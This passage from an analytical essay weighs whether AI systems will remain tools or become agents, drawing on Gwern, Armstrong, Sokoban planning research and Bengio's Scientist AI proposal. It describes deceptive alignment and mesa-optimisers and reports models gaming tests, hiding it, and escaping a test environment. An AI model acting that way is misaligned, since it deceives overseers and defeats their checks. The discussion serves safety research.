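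AlphaFold's task has one kind of input and one kind of output, while a research proof may need ideas from anywhere in mathematics. This fits the pattern in the smaller tests. But a computer can check a proof, which isn't true of most work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that general models can do original work, but weaker evidence that they will displace specialised systems everywhere.

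### The cost of waiting for a human

The best-known argument that agents will displace tools is the essay by Gwern, and half of it is economic. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest keeps its old speed, then for the whole job

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

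Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, including 10 minutes of human review. If an AI system does the other 90 minutes of work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 minutes and the whole job takes 10.9, which is about nine times faster than before. As long as a human still spends 10 minutes on review, no system can make the job more than ten times faster.

| AI's speed on its 90% of the job | Speedup with human review | Speedup without review |
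|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 11 |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 111 |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 1,111 |

Dropping the review therefore increases speed more as AI improves. It roughly doubles the speed of the slowest system in the table and multiplies that of the fastest by more than 100. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a human who accounts for half the delay in each decision would stop the firm from ever trading more than twice as fast. He argues that at some point it becomes worth replacing the human even with an AI that is worse in other respects.

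Human review may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Drivers who follow GPS directions lose the skill to notice bad directions. He adds that people rarely want advice for its own sake. For example, a driver who asks for a route wants to be at the destination.

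AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* makes the same economic case. Once a planning tool is much more competent than people, keeping people in the loop makes it less efficient, less profitable and less competitive. Some work, such as carrying out a difficult new research programme, may also require agents. And some people will build agents for reasons other than profit, including wanting to create a new species.

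The arithmetic assumes that a person reviews every job and that no job can finish until its review is done. A company can relax either assumption. If the human in the example checks only one job in ten, review takes an average of one minute per job, and the work runs about 53 times faster instead of nine times. Ten reviewers working in parallel can approve ten times as many jobs, although each job still takes 10.9 minutes and the company has to pay all ten reviewers. Parallel review suits insurance claims better than trading or driving, where the delay itself causes harm.

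Reviewing only a sample of jobs has a different drawback for the proposal. If people review one job in ten before it takes effect, the system acts on its own in the other nine. It remains under human oversight, but it is no longer a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep control of AI, but they agree with Gwern that requiring human approval of every step usually becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods between full approval and none. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitors can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and the system can refer uncertain or risky decisions to a human. Designers can also limit its access to what the task needs and make its actions reversible. These methods are a good answer to the fear that competition will remove humans altogether, but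 they are ways to control agents rather than to keep AI systems as tools.

### Whether agents also think better

In the other, more ambitious half of his essay, Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions, because choosing actions helps a system learn and reason. Even within a single calculation, a system can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep working. During training, it can choose the examples that will teach it most, and some systems can run experiments to get new examples.

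A toy problem shows how much a system can gain by choosing its own examples. Suppose it must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. With random examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to get within ε of that point. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining interval every time, so the number needed grows only with log(1/ε). For a precision of 1%, that means about 7 examples instead of roughly 100.

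Choosing actions also exposes a system to situations missing from its training data. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to the level of a professional Go player. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in human games. A system that learns only from human games may respond badly to a terrible strategy, because no competent player ever tried it.

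Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. Let *T* be the set of things a tool can do, *A* the set of things an agent can do, and *V* the value of the result. Since *A* contains everything in *T*,

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*

The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and operates long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. The proof compares the best possible systems, while a company must choose among systems it can afford to build. Gwern grants that agents are harder to implement and may need much more computation to train.

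The proof has no bearing on safety. By the same reasoning, the worst thing an agent can do is at least as bad as the worst thing a tool can do, because an agent can fail in every way a tool can and perhaps in others. If *V* measures only what the customer gets, it also leaves out harm to everyone else.

Gwern also defines action too broadly. The definition includes choosing which training example to study next or which part of an image to examine, and these choices change nothing outside the computer. A developer could let a system make them during training and still release it as a tool that only displays answers. AlphaGo learned by acting in a game, but a person can use the finished program just to see its suggested move. Gwern's argument is stronger for tasks such as controlling a robot arm, where the system has to try movements to learn which ones work.

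OpenAI's programming results illustrate both points. Through reinforcement learning, o3 learned to write a simple, slow program and compare its output with that of a faster one before submitting an answer, a check that nobody had designed for it. This supports Gwern's claim that actions improve reasoning, but the actions were calculations and tests of code, and o3 produced a program that a human could read before using it.

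The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different account of where the intelligence comes from in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than the strongest athlete, though the forklift has no aims. Barak suggested that a model trained to predict text is a forklift for intelligence, which either a person or an AI agent can use. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind models such as GPT-3.5 went into predicting the next piece of text, and that only a light additional layer turned the result into a chatbot. Training on this scale takes an enormous number of small adjustments, more than a system could ever make if it had to act in the world and wait for a reward before each one.

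Barak saw tools and agents as a matter of specialisation, in which a large static predictor does most of the intellectual work and people build agents on top of it for particular purposes. He did not dispute that people would build useful agents, or claim that a human must always stay in the loop. His view weakens the claim that agency is the main source of intelligence, but it does not answer the economic argument. One commenter replied that such predictors are easy to turn into agents and that competition gives people a reason to do it. The 99.9% figure dates from 2023, and OpenAI's later gains in programming came from much more reinforcement learning, so prediction is probably now a smaller part of the total.

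### Law, institutions and what customers buy

Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the competitive pressure to use them will remain. Law can also change that pressure. An agent that saves its owner an hour but risks a large loss for someone else is profitable only if the owner doesn't have to pay for the loss. The liability rules Aguirre proposes would make developers pay for such losses.

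As precedents, Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. They argue that these races ended when regulation forced companies to bear the cost of accidents. Their recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader in safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a reputation for lax safety. They believe that safety contributed to commercial success in this industry. They exclude military AI from the analysis because its dynamics are different.

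The example is good evidence that competition need not reward recklessness, since regulation helped a safer narrow agent beat less safe ones. But Waymo's cars drive without a person approving each turn, so their success is poor evidence that law will preserve tools. To favour tools, a law would have to make autonomy itself more expensive, as Aguirre's rules do for autonomous systems that are also general and highly capable.

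Institutions may matter more than law or AI design. Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Rentosertib's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps little if other steps take most of the time, which favours tools over agents. If designing a drug took 10% of the time needed to bring it to patients, a system that designed it instantly would speed up the whole process by only about 11%. Removing the chemist who reviews the design would save almost no time. The pressure to use agents should be strongest where few outside steps slow the work down, as in trading, programming and personal errands.

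There is already a market for agents that run personal errands. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in August (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). He expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

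People who open an account don't necessarily use it regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Still, Muse's early numbers show that millions of people will at least try a general agent soon after its release, and that a very large company expects to profit from it. Wide use may also make agents better. Reed argues that for most work outside programming, the data AI needs for practice will come only from deploying it in the real economy, which gives companies another reason to release agents early.

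## Whether narrow systems and tools stay safe

Even if companies built only limited systems, those systems might not stay limited. AISafety.info's entry *What is tool AI?* briefly describes this worry, but it defines a tool AI as a type of artificial general intelligence that has a limited range of action and only assists people. Its warnings therefore don't necessarily apply to narrow AI. A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold is a good test case because it is about as narrow as a valuable system can be.

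One warning is that a tool may offer choices too complicated for people to evaluate, which would make their approval a formality. This is mostly not a problem for a structure predictor, because biologists know how to check a predicted structure in a laboratory, though doing so is slow and expensive. Nobody has a comparable test for a general tool's twenty-year economic plan.

The entry also warns that tools may turn into agents. People may convert them on purpose because agents compete better, as Gwern argued. Tools may also become agents during development, because a complex domain pushes a system to become a general optimiser. The entry gives no evidence for this second claim, but recent experiments are relevant to it.

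### Connecting a model to actions

The simplest way to turn a tool into an agent is to connect it to a program that carries out its replies, like Tallinn's "master" program. Since November 2024 developers have had a common standard for this, the Model Context Protocol, which lets a language model call outside programs. Developers call these programs "tools", not to be confused with a tool AI, which is a system that people use.

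*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them by what they let an agent do and how open an environment they reach.

| | Perception (reads data) | Reasoning (analyses data) | Action (changes something) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow-purpose** | Search for event tickets | Work through biomedical questions | Send cryptocurrency |
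| **General-purpose** | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

Human experts agreed with the model's column choice 81% of the time and its row choice 72%, so the results on generality are less certain.

Stein used monthly downloads to estimate use. Action tools rose from 27% of use to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of use, and nearly all of their downloads were of tools that can act. Much of the growth came from programs that control a web browser or a whole computer. Stein also found signs of AI help in writing 6% of new packages in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

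Stein's figures cover only public tools, while many companies build their own private connections. Download records existed for 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and a download doesn't show that an agent used the package. Software and IT packages made up 90% of downloads, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures also don't show how often a person approves an action. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically let them take at most ten steps before a human intervened.

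Even so, the trend is good evidence that people will give general models the power to act once it is easy to do. It isn't evidence that narrow systems become general, because the models behind these agents were already general and only the set of things they could do grew. Stein's "narrow-purpose" label refers to the environment a tool gives access to, not to the knowledge of the model using it.

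The findings also suggest where limits on an agent's actions could apply. A misaligned agent that has only reasoning tools can still deceive its users, as Stein points out, but it can't act by itself. A regulator can easily see what a cryptocurrency-transfer tool is for, but a browser tool is harder to judge because it can download either a necessary file or malware.

Connecting a structure predictor to a laboratory robot that makes and tests proteins would create an agent, but still a narrow one. The change is bigger when a general agent calls the predictor, because the combination is a general agent with expert knowledge of proteins, even though nobody has altered the predictor. Drexler's services also combine narrow parts, so their safety depends on what combines them. This route therefore threatens the safety of general tools directly, but it threatens that of narrow systems only when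 they are used as components.

### What training on hard tasks produces

A second route is training, in which developers adjust a model's parameters until its outputs score well but don't write the procedure that produces those outputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this procedure might be a search, because a model that has to handle varied inputs may do better by planning each answer than by memorising one for every situation. The result is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, a process inside the model that nobody programmed and that searches for ways to reach a goal. This can happen even in a model trained only to predict the next word. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that a search procedure can be very compact and still generate complex behaviour, and that training tends to favour compact procedures.

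A model may also learn a different goal from the one the developers scored, because the two only have to match on the training data. For example, a classifier trained only on white dogs and dark cats can score perfectly by learning to label white animals as dogs. If a model had a different goal and understood that it was in training, it might behave well to keep training from changing that goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

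Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this kind of reasoning to tools in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so they can't make a system docile just by wanting it to be. They also argue that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven and more like agents. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and according to users, it sometimes hid this. Another example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

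These cases support the claim about general models, since they show systems taking steps nobody asked for. But a model can cheat on a test because cheating scored well in training, without having any goal beyond the test. None of the cases involves a narrow system.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a network that played the puzzle game Sokoban planned ahead or had just picked up good habits. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how it works.

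They first trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity and predict which way the next box would leave each square. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board, so the network was representing its own future moves. They then watched these predictions change while the network computed. The predicted routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. Finally, they could steer the network into following a different plan by altering its internal activity to represent that plan.

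In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Particular channels store the direction a box will leave each square, and the network's weights extend a route one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and deletes the last few steps, so another route can replace it. Erasing the memory in the 59 channels that held routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%. When the team multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

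This is strong evidence that training on a hard, narrow task can produce planning that nobody programmed. But the plans contained only moves on a grid, and both teams studied how the network plans, not whether it has a goal other than solving the puzzle. The AISafety.info entry describes pressure to become a "general optimizer", but becoming general and becoming an optimiser can happen separately, and the Sokoban network became an optimiser while staying narrow.

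Accidental generality, in which a system acquires abilities far outside its intended task, seems to depend more on the training data than on the difficulty of the task. Human writing covers almost everything people do, so a model that learns to predict it picks up many skills, as GPT-4 did. A model that predicts protein structures learns from protein sequences and known structures, which contain nothing about laboratory staff or computer security. Harder training might give it a deeper model of chemistry, and perhaps an internal search over ways to fold a protein, but it is hard to see how it would learn to deceive anyone.

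Other specialised systems are less reliably safe. A program that negotiates contracts has to model what the other side believes, which is much of what deception requires. Products built on general models keep those models' abilities. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that extra training on a narrow task can make a language model broadly misaligned.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

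A tool might also become an agent because people follow its advice, as Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the energy, money and influence they have. The AI is also one of their resources, so a good plan would make the most of it too. One way to do that is to turn it into an agent with that goal. This plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable, and for a very capable AI it may be the best plan for almost any goal.

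The danger in a plan may not be obvious. The plan might copy the AI's software into another design or, as a side effect, lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

The central argument doesn't require the tool to have a motive, although Armstrong wrote that it would be "motivated" to bring this about. A program that ranks plans by expected success will put this one first if it scores highest, just as a route planner puts the fastest road first. A reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that even a tool that stops after suggesting a plan can suggest one that turns it into an agent.

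The argument requires three things of the tool. It must have enough information about AI systems, or about itself, to include them in its plans. It must predict that an agent would do better than people following instructions. And its scoring must leave out what people lose by giving up control. Another reader illustrated the scoring problem with a machine that has two modules, each for a different type of problem. Asked to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, the machine sells the second module on eBay. It does this without any hostility, because its scoring doesn't account for the possibility that its owner might need the module later.

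Armstrong conceded that he had described a toy case and that finding out how far it generalises would be a much longer project. In the mild version, which now seems quite ordinary, a chatbot asked for the cheapest way to clear a backlog of invoices may well recommend an AI agent. This may be good advice, and the user can recognise it and refuse. The danger lies in long plans that people already approve without scrutiny and whose side effects nobody notices. To conceal something deliberately, the system would also have to choose its words for their effect on the reader, a possibility Yudkowsky raised in 2012.

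A structure predictor can't make this recommendation because it outputs only the positions of atoms. The Sokoban network does plan, but it can't make the recommendation either because its plans consist of moves in four directions. Armstrong's argument applies to tools that make real-world plans and can represent what an AI agent is, which means general tools and perhaps some broad specialised ones.

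### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most developed technical reply is a proposal for a general system that predicts but has no goals for the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call it the Scientist AI Predictor. Someone gives it a context *x* and a statement *y*, and it returns a probability that *y* is true. The target for that answer is

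*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

where *D* is a fixed set of training data. This is the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after starting from a broad set of hypotheses and updating on all the data.

The proposal's first safeguard is to separate facts from reports of what someone said in the training data, because a model that learns to imitate people may also learn to imitate their drives, such as self-preservation. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the training record states that the website made the claim. The predictor has to explain why someone would write this and separately estimate whether it is true. It would treat a text about wanting to survive as evidence about the person who wrote it.

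The second safeguard limits what training can reward. Suppose a company trained a system to forecast share prices and kept whichever version proved most accurate. A version whose published forecasts moved the market towards its predictions would have an advantage, so over time the company would be selecting for influence over the market. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring that training compare the predictor's answers only with what the fixed data support, and never reward or select a version because of what happened, or might happen, after people saw its answers. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

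The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and a separate program uses these forecasts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the program uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

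The same separation applies to outside programs such as databases and simulations. The predictor may use one only to make its answer to the current question more accurate. It may use the result only as information for that answer, and a newly retrieved document first goes through the process that separates facts from claims. If a learned component chooses which programs to call, it must be judged by how much it improves prediction, not by its effect on the world. Any agency is in the surrounding program, where people can inspect it.

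Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor anyway. They consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, and prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors whose answers are equally far from the target. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

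They argue that *R* should be tiny. For example, suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors can have a common cause, such as a learned optimiser inside the predictor.

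They answer that a dangerous optimiser would either show up in the explanations the predictor has to give, or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises and does not select for. This is plausible, but it depends on *C* being small. If training favours compact search procedures, as *Institutional AI* maintains, it might produce coordinated errors much more often than chance would. Bengio and colleagues assume a limit on *C* and argue for it informally. They note that experiments could refute a claim that *R* is small but couldn't prove it.

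Much of the engineering also remains. The proposal states what sorting facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. Its accuracy results hold in the limit of enough data and computation. The proposal also calls for training a predictor from scratch on the sorted data, so a company couldn't get the same guarantee by adjusting an existing language model.

The proposal seriously addresses the fear that training will create hidden goals, because it removes the most direct reason for a system to acquire them. It does less about the other two routes. A program that asked the predictor about thousands of plans and picked the most promising could still arrive at Armstrong's recommendation, though the guardrail might catch it. Nothing stops people from building an agent around the predictor, either. Bengio and colleagues expect some to do so and leave the safety of such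 agents to later work. A structure predictor trained on a fixed set of known structures already nearly meets their condition on training, which is another reason to worry less about that kind of system.

### Narrow systems that are dangerous anyway

A narrow system that takes no actions can still help someone do great harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a malicious expert developing a new biological weapon, who needs a model with powerful biological abilities, not a general one. Narrow systems could also help people carry out large cyber attacks or build a dirty bomb. Transformer says that loss of control, however, does depend on general AI. Because AI progress is uneven, Transformer expects the first society-scale risks to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

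The usual reply is that this is misuse, and that making a system narrow or keeping it a tool is meant to prevent a different problem, misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misuse as people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The system may work exactly as its designers intended, whereas a misaligned system pursues something they did not want. Bengio and colleagues likewise exclude misuse from their guarantee.

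The distinction is sound, and it affects which safeguards work. Requiring human approval offers no protection when the person approving intends the harm. More useful measures include restricting who can use a dangerous model, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and fixing software flaws before attackers find them. Narrowness helps a little, since a general model might also teach a novice how to run a laboratory or avoid the police, which a model trained only on proteins can't do.

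Narrow systems can also cause harm without being misused. Transformer mentions translators who have lost work to AI, and a narrow translation system could put translators out of work while working perfectly for every customer. Grey and Segerie class mass unemployment as a systemic risk, which arises from AI's place in society without anyone intending it.

The objection also exposes a weakness in rules that treat narrowness as a sign of safety. Under Aguirre's plan, a highly capable model that only designs viruses would need no approval before training, and it could escape strict liability by qualifying as narrow. Depending on the model's use, his plan may require a safety case before release, but someone could steal the model before then.
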